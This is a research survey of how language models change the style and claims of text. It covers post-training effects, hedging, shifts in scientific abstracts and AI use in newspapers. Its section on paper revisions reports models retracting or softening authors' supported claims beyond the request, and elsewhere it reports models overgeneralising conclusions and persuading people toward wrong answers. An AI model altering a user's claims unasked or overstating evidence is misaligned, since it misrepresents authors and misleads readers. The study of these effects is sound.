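*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the stages of post-training that OpenAI used before ChatGPT. People first wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. People then ranked several of the model's own answers from best to worst, and further training made the model more likely to give the kind they ranked highly. Raters preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained this way to answers from a model with 175 billion parameters without this training.

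If those raters slightly prefer familiar wording, the effect on style could be large. In the usual mathematical description of this training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability p multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β sets how closely the model must stay to its old behaviour. Suppose part of the score is a bonus for familiarity, equal to a × log p. The new probability is then proportional to p^(1 + a/β). This has the same form as lowering the temperature, except that the change is built into the model. If a/β is 1, a 60:40 split between two phrasings becomes 69:31. If it is 4, the split becomes 88:12.

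Evidence supports several parts of this account. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made models' writing more predictable, and cites research that attributes this partly to human raters' preference for familiar text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes work by Liu, who found that training models to imitate human examples preserved variety, while training them on preferences reduced it. After preference training, the model's repeated answers to 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in a standard test all meant the same thing.

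Training may also exaggerate what raters like. Developers can't ask people to judge every answer, so they train a second model, called a preference model, to predict the judgments. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of answers that isolated particular quirks of style, and the models' choices went against the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. Few raters may therefore have wanted some of the style that readers complain about.

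This research can explain why models' texts resemble each other, but texts can be similar without being vague, so inferring evasiveness from that similarity is still a guess.

### Even-handed by design?

Developers also have a commercial reason to train models to be balanced on contested questions, since people of every political view use the same product. That could explain the neutral essays about money, especially the "complex and multifaceted" reply. But the model could also have learned to reply that way from raters who liked balanced answers, even if the developer had no policy of balance, and the essay study doesn't show which explanation is right.

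The editing results are also hard to reconcile with a general pull toward neutrality. The essays on self-driving cars shifted toward approval rather than neutrality, and the rewritten speeches from Congress came to resemble one party's speeches more than the other's. Even-handedness may shape how a model answers questions, but it doesn't explain how the model changes an argument someone has already made.

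### What users ask for

The remaining possible cause is the user's prompt, which is often something like "improve this" and leaves the model to decide what improvement means. In van Nuenen's experiment, prompting the model with "Please rewrite the following story" instead changed the texts about as much. Asking it to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone cut the average size of the changes by 32 per cent.

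Giving the model more guidance has had limited success. Reinhart and colleagues supplied a 500-word sample of the author's prose, and the model still used too many nouns. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) likewise reports that prompting only marginally reduced some of the differences. Assigning a narrow task seems to work better than describing the desired style, since the grammar edits had a small effect, although one of them reversed the argument about self-driving cars.

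Asking a model to preserve a writer's voice also does more to limit what it adds than what it removes. In van Nuenen's results, the request reduced the growth in emotional words and in word length by about 55 per cent, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10 to 15 per cent. A press officer who asks a model to keep the council's voice can expect fewer flourishes in the draft, but should still check that the model hasn't removed phrases such as "we will repair".

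## When do models add qualifications, and when do they remove them?

In one grammar edit to the self-driving essays, Claude Haiku deleted a student's "perhaps" and added a condition of its own. People could cite that edit to argue either that models hedge everything or that they sound too sure. To find out when models add qualifications and when they remove them, researchers have to give several models the same text and vary the instructions.

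### Papers revised to survive review

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had twelve models revise paragraphs from computer-science papers. They used 77 paragraphs from 20 papers, all older than ChatGPT. Some paragraphs compared the work with earlier research or listed its contributions, and others analysed results or discussed what they meant. The researchers gave the models each paragraph with a sentence on where in the paper it came from, and asked for a revision that "holds up under peer review". Eight of the models were from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-6-astra. The others were two Claude models from Anthropic, one model from DeepSeek, and xAI's Grok.

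Another model, which did not know who had written a text, then compared every sentence with the original paragraph. It marked a sentence as containing an ungrounded qualification if the sentence did any of the following:

- stated that the results do not show something, or told readers how not to interpret them;
- raised a doubt or limitation that the original did not contain;
- confined a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them.

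A limitation that the authors had reported themselves, such as a dataset on which a rival method won, did not count. The main measure is a simple rate:

rate = 100 × (sentences with an ungrounded qualification) / (words in all the texts)

Liao and colleagues checked the marking by planting sentences of known type in the paragraphs. The model marked 97 per cent of the planted ungrounded qualifications and 6 per cent of the planted claims and genuine limitations.

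The authors' own paragraphs scored 0.04 on this measure. The table shows how some of the models changed them, first when asked only to polish the text and then when asked to prepare it for review. A claim is "softened" if the rewrite makes it more tentative or limits it to the tested settings, and "retracted" if the rewrite denies that the authors have shown it.

| Model | Rate, polish only | Rate, revise for review | Same, result analysis only | Claims softened for review | Claims retracted for review |
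|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.03 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 17% | 1.0% |

In paragraphs that analyse results, GPT-6-astra wrote one ungrounded qualification every 77 words (1.30 per 100 words), while the authors wrote one every 2,500. Claude and DeepSeek added almost none, and most of Grok's were in discussion paragraphs. So some recent models qualify heavily, which a test of GPT-4o alone would have missed.

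The OpenAI models from GPT-5.1 onwards were set to reason at length before answering, and the older ones were not. That setting can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 stayed close to the authors' rate.

Some rewrites also lost details. One paper cited earlier studies that found unsupported facts in 30 to 50 per cent of the summaries in a certain type of dataset. GPT-6-astra dropped the figure, said only that earlier analyses had identified such summaries, and warned against generalizing about how people build these datasets. A reader could have checked the original sentence against the cited studies, but the new one would be true even if those studies had found only a handful of bad summaries.

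GPT-6-astra also qualified its own writing. For 16 of the papers, Liao and colleagues gave the models a sheet listing the method and every reported result, without the authors' interpretations, and asked them to write the paragraphs from scratch. The differences between models were smaller, but GPT-6-astra still had the highest rates of qualification in result analysis (0.52) and discussion (0.98). The sheet included the unfavourable results, so missing data doesn't explain the model's hedging.

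### What sets it off

Models may add qualifications because they write as if for a critic. Liao and colleagues tested this by changing the request and keeping the paragraphs the same. When asked for polishing, all six models tested kept the rate of qualifications at the authors' level, whether or not the request mentioned that the paper was going to a leading conference. Asking for a paragraph that would hold up under review raised the rate in the newer OpenAI models. Asking the model to address "the concerns a peer reviewer is likely to raise" raised it most, and even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added qualifications then.

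High stakes alone had much less effect. Asking a model to maximize the paper's chances of acceptance produced far fewer qualifications than asking it to address criticism, even though authors address criticism to get their papers accepted.

Models also add qualifications when the prompt doesn't mention a critic. When asked only to make the paragraph "scientifically accurate", GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 added as many qualifications as they had when preparing it for review, and GPT-6-astra added them at about 80 per cent of its review rate. Asking for each claim to be "stated as strongly as the evidence warrants" halved GPT-6-astra's rate, from 0.77 to 0.39, which was still far higher than its rate when polishing. These prompts all ask the model to judge the claims as well as the wording, but a model that sees only one paragraph has little to judge them by.

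In another test, the effect was stronger when a model reviewed the paragraph, revised it to answer its own review, and repeated both steps twice. After one round, three OpenAI models had retracted between 11 and 25 per cent of the authors' claims. In one paper, "this network has better stability properties" became a statement that the authors "do not claim" this. Claude Opus 5.5 also added qualifications, but it retracted only 1.2 per cent of the claims. By the third round, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length.

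### Was the caution deserved?

An ungrounded qualification can still be correct. The model may judge that a claim is too strong, and the rest of the paper, which it hasn't seen, may confirm this. Two PhD students therefore checked GPT-6-astra's changes against the full papers, without knowing which model or prompt had produced each change. They examined 58 claims from the rewrites that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns. The software had marked 46 of these claims as retracted.

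The students agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions, and both considered 13 of those warranted and one unnecessary. Across all the changes, they approved all 20 that were made to claims both thought overstated or contradicted by the paper, and called all four changes to well-supported claims unnecessary. In one warranted retraction, the authors had written that their method did better on certain datasets because those were simpler. GPT-6-astra objected that the comparison did not isolate the length of the inputs, and the paper had indeed never separated length from the datasets' other features.

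One unnecessary change concerned plain-language summaries in the journal eLife. GPT-6-astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". That is true, but the authors had also used readability scores to confirm that these summaries simplify research more.

The students judged the added qualifications less favorably than the retractions. They assessed 60 qualifications, 36 by GPT-6-astra and the rest by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both students found 36 of the 60 redundant, meaning they were not wrong but told a careful reader nothing new. They agreed that 16 were warranted and three were wrong. GPT-6-astra was therefore fairly good at spotting overstatement but much worse at leaving sound claims alone.

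The students classified far fewer changes as retractions than the software did, so the retraction rates in the table may be too high. The ranking is more reliable, because two other models that repeated the count on a sample also found the most retractions in GPT-6-astra's rewrites. All the paragraphs came from English computer-science papers, and each model rewrote each one only once. This kind of experiment also can't show which part of OpenAI's training caused the behaviour.

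### Reviewers liked it, readers did not

Conferences and individual scientists now use models to help review papers, so Liao and colleagues had two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, score the paragraphs from 1 to 10. On average, paragraphs that GPT-6-astra had rewritten to address a reviewer's concerns scored 1.22 points higher overall than versions it had only polished, and 1.84 points higher for soundness. Because these two versions differ in many ways, the researchers then had Grok delete only the ungrounded qualifications from four models' rewrites. Overall scores fell by 0.82 points on average. They fell most where Grok had deleted most, which suggests that part of the drop came from lost content, but they still fell by 0.41 points where it had removed less than 15 per cent of the words.

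Four PhD students in computer science read 20 of GPT-6-astra's paragraphs, each in either the polished or the defended version. They rated the defended versions less easy to read (5.05 against 5.75 on a scale from 1 to 7) and more effort to read (3.60 against 2.55 on the same scale). The biggest drop was in how certain the authors seemed, from 4.35 out of 5 in the polished versions to 3.38 in the defended ones. All four answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the qualifications did not stop them understanding the text. Four readers are too few to say much about readers in general.

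If AI reviewers reward qualifications, authors have a reason to keep them, and a model trained on the reviewers' scores would add more. But another experiment found that AI reviewers preferred confident writing. For *Style over Substance?*, Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference submissions in a more confident style and a more cautious one, telling it to keep the scientific content the same. All six reviewing models scored the confident version higher more often than they scored the cautious version higher, by ratios between 1.3 and 7.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21 per cent of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8 per cent only in the cautious one. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models tested.

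The two results may be compatible, because the qualifications were different. The cautious versions in Vasu and colleagues' experiment added words of doubt to otherwise unchanged claims, such as changing "is challenging" to "appears challenging". GPT-6-astra usually added statements of what the evidence did not show. A reviewer who asks whether the claims match the evidence could reasonably reward a stated limit and penalize a vague "appears". The experiments also used different reviewing models, and one used whole papers while the other used single paragraphs, so this explanation needs a direct test. If it is correct, AI review would encourage writers both to sound sure and to add disclaimers.

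### When models sound surer than people

Models asked to persuade someone hedge less than people do. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 354 people took a quiz while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another 354 took it while chatting with a person. The chat partner tried to talk them into a particular answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the most successful human persuaders earned a bonus. A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3. The human persuaders used hedging words roughly 40 per cent more often than the two models.

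Claude was also more persuasive. Quiz takers gave the answer it argued for 67.5 per cent of the time, against 59.9 per cent for human persuaders. Its lack of hedging does not seem to be the reason, since persuaders who hedged less were no more successful. Words of extreme certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", did predict success, and they account for about 1.5 points of Claude's lead in the researchers' statistical model. That analysis was exploratory, and its word list leaves out "definitely", which Claude used repeatedly in the published chats.

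Liu and colleagues told both models to be very concise, to play a persuader and never to give disclaimers. The 40 per cent gap therefore shows that a model will drop its hedges for someone who wants to win an argument, not how models write without such instructions. This is relevant to political writing, where many users will want to win an argument.

There is some evidence that models are overconfident without such instructions. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports a finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models hedge little because they tend to put being helpful and decisive ahead of expressing uncertainty. *SciZoom* (2026) found 22.8 per cent fewer hedging words in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, although the decline may have other causes.

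A model can also make a claim stronger without removing hedges such as "may" or "might". Suppose a council reports that "in a trial on 12 bridges, the new sealant reduced cracking". A summary that reads "the new sealant reduces cracking" turns a result about 12 bridges into a general claim. Similarly, dropping "the minister said" from an opinion makes it read as fact.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined whether ten models broadened the conclusions of scientific texts in 4,900 summaries. The researchers counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the numbers that limited it, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For medical articles that experts had also summarized, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries. The Claude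 models broadened conclusions least. The researchers checked only whether conclusions went beyond the source, so some of the broad ones may be justified.

Telling ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies made it draw broad conclusions more often. Peters and Chin-Yee found such conclusions in 20 of 100 medical abstracts, in 65 of the model's summaries when they simply asked for a summary, and in 80 when they added the instruction. A similar instruction led GPT-6-astra to add many qualifications. The task may explain the difference, since a summary has to leave things out and a revision doesn't, or the models may, since the newest ones that Peters and Chin-Yee tested date from early 2025. Either way, a writer can't assume that asking for accuracy will leave a text's qualifications unchanged.

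### Doubt without a reason

Counting qualifications also doesn't show whether they inform the reader. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) distinguishes doubt that has an identifiable basis from doubt that is only a manner of speaking. "Judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond" is grounded, because the reader learns what the judgement rests on and how firm it is. Bakhshi calls "It depends on how one defines causation" performed, because it mentions a condition without stating it. Stock phrases that call a question "deeply nuanced" are also performed. The chatbot reply that called money and happiness "complex and multifaceted" would fit this category too.

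Bakhshi compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google. The models gave reasons for doubt about as often as people did, with 24 such "grounded markers" per 100 sentences, compared with 28 for experts and 18 for non-experts. But they expressed doubt without giving reasons more often, with about 11 "performed markers" per 100 sentences, compared with about 6 for either human group. They also left the question open at the end of 24 per cent of their essays, compared with 3 per cent for experts and 8 per cent for non-experts.

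These figures are less reliable than they look. A model did the labelling, and Bakhshi did not check its labels against those of human readers. The grounded category also includes boosters such as "certainly" and "clearly", and even a "perhaps" with no reason given. The prompt told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", but the human authors had no such instruction. Bakhshi suspects that this made the models use fewer empty hedges than they normally would. It could equally have made them use more, because a model that is confident in its answer can follow an instruction to show uncertainty only by adding empty hedges.

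### How both complaints can be right

People disagree about whether models hedge partly because they count different things. GPT-6-astra's sentence about eLife contains none of the hedging words on the list used in the persuasion experiment, so it would count as confident by that measure. Yet it withdraws a claim that the authors had supported.

It also matters which claims a model hedges. A careful writer hedges the claims that are likely to be wrong. If a model's hedges have little to do with its reliability, it will hedge reliable claims too much and unreliable ones too little. Making it hedge more or less overall would fix only one of these faults. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which models' expressions of doubt did not reliably match their internal confidence.

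Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, provide numbers that show how this works. They asked five openly available models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one with a key detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the chief's name. Faced with the incomplete questions, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and otherwise answered. Across both versions, 75.3 per cent of the wrong answers carried no hedge. Per 100 answers, the results come to roughly this:

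| | Hedged | Not hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 6 | 50 |
| Wrong | 11 | 33 |

The models hedged six correct answers, which suggests they were too timid, but gave 33 wrong answers without a hedge, which suggests they were too sure. Hedged answers were wrong more often than the others (64 per cent against 40 per cent), but hedging was still a weak guide to which answers were wrong. If a reader took one right and one wrong answer at random and guessed that the more hedged one was wrong, tossing a coin when they were equally hedged, the guess would be correct only 56 per cent of the time. The researchers had asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging, and short answers to quiz questions are very different from press releases.

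If the results for computer-science papers carry over to public writing, much would depend on what the press officer asks for. A request to polish "The Highways Department will repair 40 bridges by 31 March 2027" would leave the promise as firm as it was. A request to prepare the same sentence for hostile questions from the opposition is much closer to the prompts that led GPT-6-astra to weaken claims. The model might add that the target does not by itself guarantee completion, a caveat the engineers never gave.

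## How have academic abstracts changed since 2022?

Researchers begin a scientific paper with an abstract, a summary of about 200 words of what they did and found. Abstracts are among the easiest kinds of public writing to study over time because there are millions of them, each has a date, and their purpose hasn't changed since ChatGPT was released. Other people rely on the claims in them, so it matters whether the wording has become firmer or more cautious.

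### How many involve a model

Kobak and colleagues estimated that language models helped write at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts in 2024, a minimum that now looks far too low. Holzwarth and colleagues, who include Kobak, applied their tighter calculation to about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. They estimate that models helped write 31 per cent of the abstracts in 2024, 53 per cent in 2025 and 68 per cent in December 2025. The December figure is 89 per cent for whole papers, because help with any part counts.

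Estimates for other fields are lower, partly because researchers used different methods. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that Liang and colleagues applied their mixture method to about 950,000 papers and found the fastest growth in computer science. Their later figures for September 2024, cited in *SciZoom*, are 22.5 per cent of abstracts in computer science, 7.7 per cent in mathematics and 8.9 per cent in the Nature family of journals. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) gives 15.3 per cent for civil and environmental engineering in 2024 and 26.9 per cent in 2025.

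Language explains some of the variation. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that models assisted 37 per cent of 2025 papers from countries where most people speak English natively and 72 per cent of those from other countries. The estimates were 28 per cent for Britain and 85 per cent for South Korea. Many authors in non-English-speaking countries presumably wanted help with their English. But authors also use models most where they interpret their results. In passages of equal length from December 2025, the estimate was 68 per cent for discussion sections and 32 per cent for methods sections.

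### A change of direction

*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, October 2026) examined the abstracts of 638,937 preprints, in four collections. Preprints are papers that scientists post online, usually before peer review. Three of the collections came from the server arXiv and ran from January 2015 to April 2026: artificial intelligence (403,247 preprints), statistics (115,255) and quantitative biology (38,424). The fourth came from medRxiv, a server for medical research, and had 82,011 preprints posted since June 2019.

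For each collection, they worked out the monthly average of 76 features of vocabulary, punctuation, readability and grammar. They then fitted an interrupted time series, a regression that allows a trend to change at a chosen date, here November 2022:

yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Iₜ + β₃Tₜ + εₜ

- yₜ is the feature's average in month t, and β₀ is the level at the start.
- β₁ is the monthly change before ChatGPT.
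- β₂ is any sudden jump in November 2022. Iₜ is 0 before that month and 1 from then on.
- β₃ is the change in the slope afterwards. Tₜ is 0 before ChatGPT and then counts the months that have passed.
- εₜ is whatever the line fails to explain.

The slope after ChatGPT's release is therefore β₁ + β₃. A negative β₃ means that the slope is lower than before, but the feature may still be becoming more common. For example, if a word gained 0.20 uses per 1,000 words each year before November 2022 and has gained 0.05 each year since, β₃ is −0.15 when expressed per year.

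Hubarava and Ineichen report β₃ per year, in standard deviations of the monthly averages before ChatGPT. Each average covers hundreds or thousands of abstracts and varies little from month to month, so a change of several standard deviations can still be too small to notice in any one abstract.

Words in abstracts have been getting longer at a faster rate. The trend in syllables per word steepened by 4.15 of these units a year in AI, 3.78 in quantitative biology, 2.75 in statistics and 1.24 in medRxiv. The trend in reading difficulty also steepened. On the Flesch–Kincaid scale, which measures difficulty in years of American schooling, the change was about half a school year per year in AI and quantitative biology, and 0.17 in medRxiv. Longer words account for 80 to 94 per cent of that change in the arXiv collections and 54 per cent in medRxiv.

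Sentence structure has become shallower. To measure depth, software links each word to the word it depends on and finds the longest chain. In "the results of the analysis of the data", the chain runs from "data" to "of" to "analysis" to "of" to "results". "The data analysis results" means the same but has a shorter chain. The trend in the deepest chain per abstract turned downwards in all four collections, by between 1.31 and 2.13 units a year.

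Other counts suggest that authors are packing more into noun phrases. In AI abstracts, words such as "the" and "a" before the object of a preposition fell from 40.6 to 24.5 per 1,000 words. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) found "the" and "of" declining in arXiv abstracts generally. When they had models from four companies rewrite 2,000 abstracts from 2022, most of the models used both words less than the human authors had. Compact phrases save space but can hide how the words relate. "The evaluation of the model" makes clear that someone evaluated the model, whereas "model evaluation" could also mean that the model did the evaluating.

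The use of connectives, the words that link steps in an argument, has changed too. In AI and statistics, authors used "thus" and "hence" less in 2023 and 2024 than earlier trends predicted, and "thereby" more. "Thereby" often introduces a participle, as in "thereby improving accuracy", a construction that Reinhart and colleagues found that models overuse. *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which covered 823,798 arXiv abstracts from 2014 to 2023, also found fewer basic connectives after ChatGPT's release, along with longer words and simpler sentences. The writing of native and non-native English speakers also became more alike.

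The timing of the changes fits ChatGPT's release in November 2022 fairly well. Hubarava and Ineichen tested this by moving the break in their regression to January of earlier years, for five features in each collection. November 2022 gave the largest change in 19 of the 20 comparisons, and the exception was word length in statistics abstracts. Earlier dates usually gave changes in the same direction, though, so some of the drift may have begun before ChatGPT. Translation software and editorial fashion could also have contributed, and the regression cannot separate their effects from those of language models.

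### Harder by formula, easier for experts

A readability formula says nothing about what a particular reader knows. The Flesch Reading Ease score, on which higher means easier, is:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Replacing "use" with "utilize" in a 20-word sentence adds two syllables, or 0.1 per word, which lowers the sentence's Flesch Reading Ease score by about 8.5 points. The longer word will hardly slow down a scientist, though it might slow down a member of the public.

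*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, a University of Stuttgart study, compares 37,760 language technology papers from the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and finds that such substitutions are common. In papers published after ChatGPT, "utilize" became more common relative to "use", "comprehensive" relative to "good", and "subsequently" relative to "then". Many of the general words that became more common also appeared more often after the researchers had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 older passages, which is stronger evidence of a link to models than a before-and-after comparison alone. The overall difference is modest, however. Given one paragraph from before ChatGPT and one from after, a statistical model using 24 features of style would pick the later one about 65 per cent of the time.

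The Stuttgart researchers also asked 20 specialists in the field to compare the originals with GPT-3.5's versions, using 200 pairs of passages. The specialists' average preference for the model's version was 0.44 for clarity and 0.25 for excitement, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 2 means a strong preference for the model. Their average preference for trustworthiness was 0.08, which could be chance. The five specialists interviewed afterwards were generally negative about AI writing, despite the favourable ratings overall.

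This is decent evidence that a model's edits can help expert readers, but it does not cover abstracts. Most of the passages came from introductions, and some of the prompts were requests for clearer text. GPT-3.5 also often deleted references, which may have made its versions read more smoothly.

### Are there fewer hedges?

Hubarava and Ineichen report two results for hedges that are easy to confuse. One is the change in trend, β₃, and the other is the gap between the average level in 2023–2024 and the level the old trend would have produced. The table gives both for hedges and for words that express certainty, in the standard-deviation units described above. An asterisk marks results that could be chance.

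| Collection | Hedges: change in yearly trend | Hedges: 2023–2024 against old trend | Certainty words: change in yearly trend | Certainty words: 2023–2024 against old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | −1.31 | +0.09* | +1.10* | +3.43 |
| Statistics | −0.98 | −0.89 | +0.70 | +1.50 |
| Quantitative biology | −0.56 | −0.94 | +0.65* | +2.46 |
| medRxiv | +0.81 | +0.91 | +1.39 | +1.98 |

The hedging trend turned downwards in the three arXiv collections and upwards in medRxiv. These figures don't show whether scientists hedge less than they did in 2022, because if the old trend was rising, hedging could be below it and still be higher than before. In AI, hedging in 2023–2024 was almost exactly on the old trend. The trend figure also uses data from 2025 and early 2026, so most of the departure may have come after 2024.

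The medical result counts against the idea that models simply remove hedges, because biomedical authors use models heavily. It is also the least reliable of the four results, since the earlier trend for medRxiv is based on only 41 months, most of them during the pandemic, when its subject matter was unusual.

*SciZoom* does report levels, for abstracts from 44,946 papers at four machine-learning conferences before and after ChatGPT's release. Ten hedging words, including "may", "could", "suggest" and "likely", fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, the 22.8 per cent drop mentioned earlier. The rate fell by 31.1 per cent at the NeurIPS conference and 20.7 per cent at ICLR, so a change in the mix of conferences can't explain the drop. But the abstracts average 177 words, so this is a change from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four, and most abstracts contained none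 of these words even before ChatGPT.

A comparison of two averages also doesn't account for any existing trend in hedging. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) cites a study of the journal Science in which hedges declined between 1997 and 2021. If machine-learning authors were already hedging less each year, some of the 22.8 per cent fall would have happened anyway. The time-series result for AI preprints in 2023–2024 is consistent with that, although it comes from different papers and a different word list.

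*SciZoom* argues that language models, rather than a change in scientific norms, caused the decline in hedges. A change in norms should also have made assertive words more common, but the frequency of seven such words, including "demonstrate", "outperform" and "prove", barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25 per 1,000 words. This argument is unconvincing because researchers could come to use "may" less often without using "prove" more often. Hubarava and Ineichen also found that the words on their certainty list were above the earlier trend in all four collections in 2023–2024. Whether abstracts have become more assertive therefore depends partly on which words are counted.

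### Stock phrases and "rather than"

Some of the wording that has spread is vague or cautious without containing a hedge. In *SciZoom*, the phrase "existing methods often" became 10.3 times as common in abstracts after ChatGPT's release, "recent advancements in" 9.5 times and "novel framework that" 8.2 times. All three are still rare, and "existing methods often" rose from 10 of 16,754 abstracts to 174 of 28,192, or 0.6 per cent. The claim "Existing methods often fail" contains no word on *SciZoom*'s list of hedges, but it names no method and gives no failure rate, so pointing to a method that works would not refute it.

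Contrasts such as "rather than" and "X, not Y" have become much more common in ACL papers. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) compared the body text of 4,744 papers from 2019 with that of 1,821 similar papers from 2026, excluding references and appendices. "Rather than" rose from 0.13 to 0.99 uses per 1,000 words. The share of papers containing it rose from 36 to 94 per cent, and those in 2026 used it eight times on average. "X, not Y" roughly quadrupled in the raw counts and rose about tenfold after correction for false matches. The often-mocked "not X but Y" rose much less, by 30 per cent before correction and about 90 per cent after, and "instead of" became less common.

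Recent models write this way even when the source material is old. Zamaraeva and colleagues gave OpenAI models the titles and abstracts of 200 papers from 2019 and asked them to write full papers. GPT-4o used "rather than" about as rarely as the human authors, but GPT-6-sol used it 1.98 times per 1,000 words, 18 times the human rate. Post-training may be part of the cause. The researchers found that raters favour the construction and that a model uses it more when told to be honest.

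Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of "rather than" without knowing which papers they came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying and about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying, though they seldom agreed on which ones. Disavowals were one type that tended to annoy them. In these, authors say what their claim does not amount to, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In a sample classified by two models, none of the 40 uses from 2019 were labelled disavowals by both, compared with 19 of the 179 from 2026.

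Disavowals also became more common when models revised their papers in response to a critical review. The share of "rather than" uses that were disavowals rose from 11 to 23 per cent in two Claude models and from 6 to 26 per cent in GPT-6-sol. Liao and colleagues found something similar when they asked models to prepare paragraphs for reviewers.

Lists of hedging words miss such caveats, so a fall in hedges can overstate the loss of caution, though perhaps not by much. If 11 per cent of "rather than" uses in 2026 are disavowals, papers contain about 0.1 disavowals per 1,000 words, while hedges in *SciZoom*'s abstracts fell by 0.43. Some disavowals, such as "a general method rather than one calibration procedure", also promote the work.

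### Clearer claims or bigger ones?

A count of hedging words can't distinguish a clearer claim from an overstated one. An author might revise "Our method may improve accuracy" to "Our method improved accuracy by two points on three test sets" or to "Our method improves accuracy". Both revisions remove the hedge "may", but the first is clearer and easier to check, while the second may claim more than the experiments support.

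Word lists also ignore how a word is used in its sentence. "We suggest a new training method" counts as a hedge on *SciZoom*'s list, although it expresses no doubt. In "Patients may leave the trial at any time", "may" gives permission. If one kind of paper becomes more common, the frequency of such words can change without any author becoming more or less careful. Hubarava and Ineichen found that the main changes in style also appeared within separate topics, but they acknowledge that their lists do not capture how hedges function in context.

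Some evidence points to stronger claims. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* cites Cunningham and colleagues, who analysed 17 million papers and found that writing in fields such as computer science and engineering has become more hyperbolic since 2023. Bao and colleagues measured a 3.2 per cent rise in positive tone from 2022 to 2023. However, positive wording does not prove overclaiming, since a good result can justify it.

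To show that a paper overclaims, researchers have to compare its claims with its evidence. Thelwall took a step towards this by having GPT-OSS 120B, an openly available OpenAI model, rate how strongly different sections of about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated the main result. In six of the journals, the abstract stated it more strongly than the discussion section, where authors usually weigh their findings at length. The two exceptions were the journals in the humanities and social sciences. The ratings are a model's estimates, and Thelwall did not compare articles from before and after 2022, so the difference may long predate the use of chatbots to write abstracts.

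## How has news writing changed?

News articles mostly report what other people did and said. A reader who doubts an article needs the names, dates and exact words to check it, so changes to these details matter more than the longer words that have spread through scientific abstracts. Newspaper editors are supposed to catch such changes before publication.

### How much of the news models write

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The commercial detector Pangram labelled 5.2 per cent of the articles AI-generated and 3.9 per cent a mixture of human and AI text, or 9.1 per cent in all.

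Two of the paper's authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, developed Pangram and have an interest in showing that AI writing is common and that their software can detect it. Two checks in the paper make the figure more believable. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, and GPTZero, a rival product, agreed on 490 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human and 392 of 500 it had labelled AI. But the old opinion pieces came from three national newspapers, so they don't show how often Pangram wrongly flags a local paper's formulaic weather reports, and weather had the highest scores of any topic. At least some of those weather flags are probably right, since one large newspaper owner, Advance Publications, openly uses AI for weather reports.

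Small newspapers seem to use AI far more than large ones, though the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Pangram flagged 9.3 per cent of articles in papers with a circulation below 100,000, and 1.7 per cent in larger ones. When Russell and colleagues averaged the newspapers' individual shares, the gap narrowed to 8.5 against 5.0 per cent. The medians were closer still, at 2.9 per cent for the small papers and 1.8 per cent for the 24 large ones. The typical small paper therefore publishes little AI text, and a minority of heavy users raise the average. Two chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, had rates above 15 per cent, while Hearst's was below 1 per cent.

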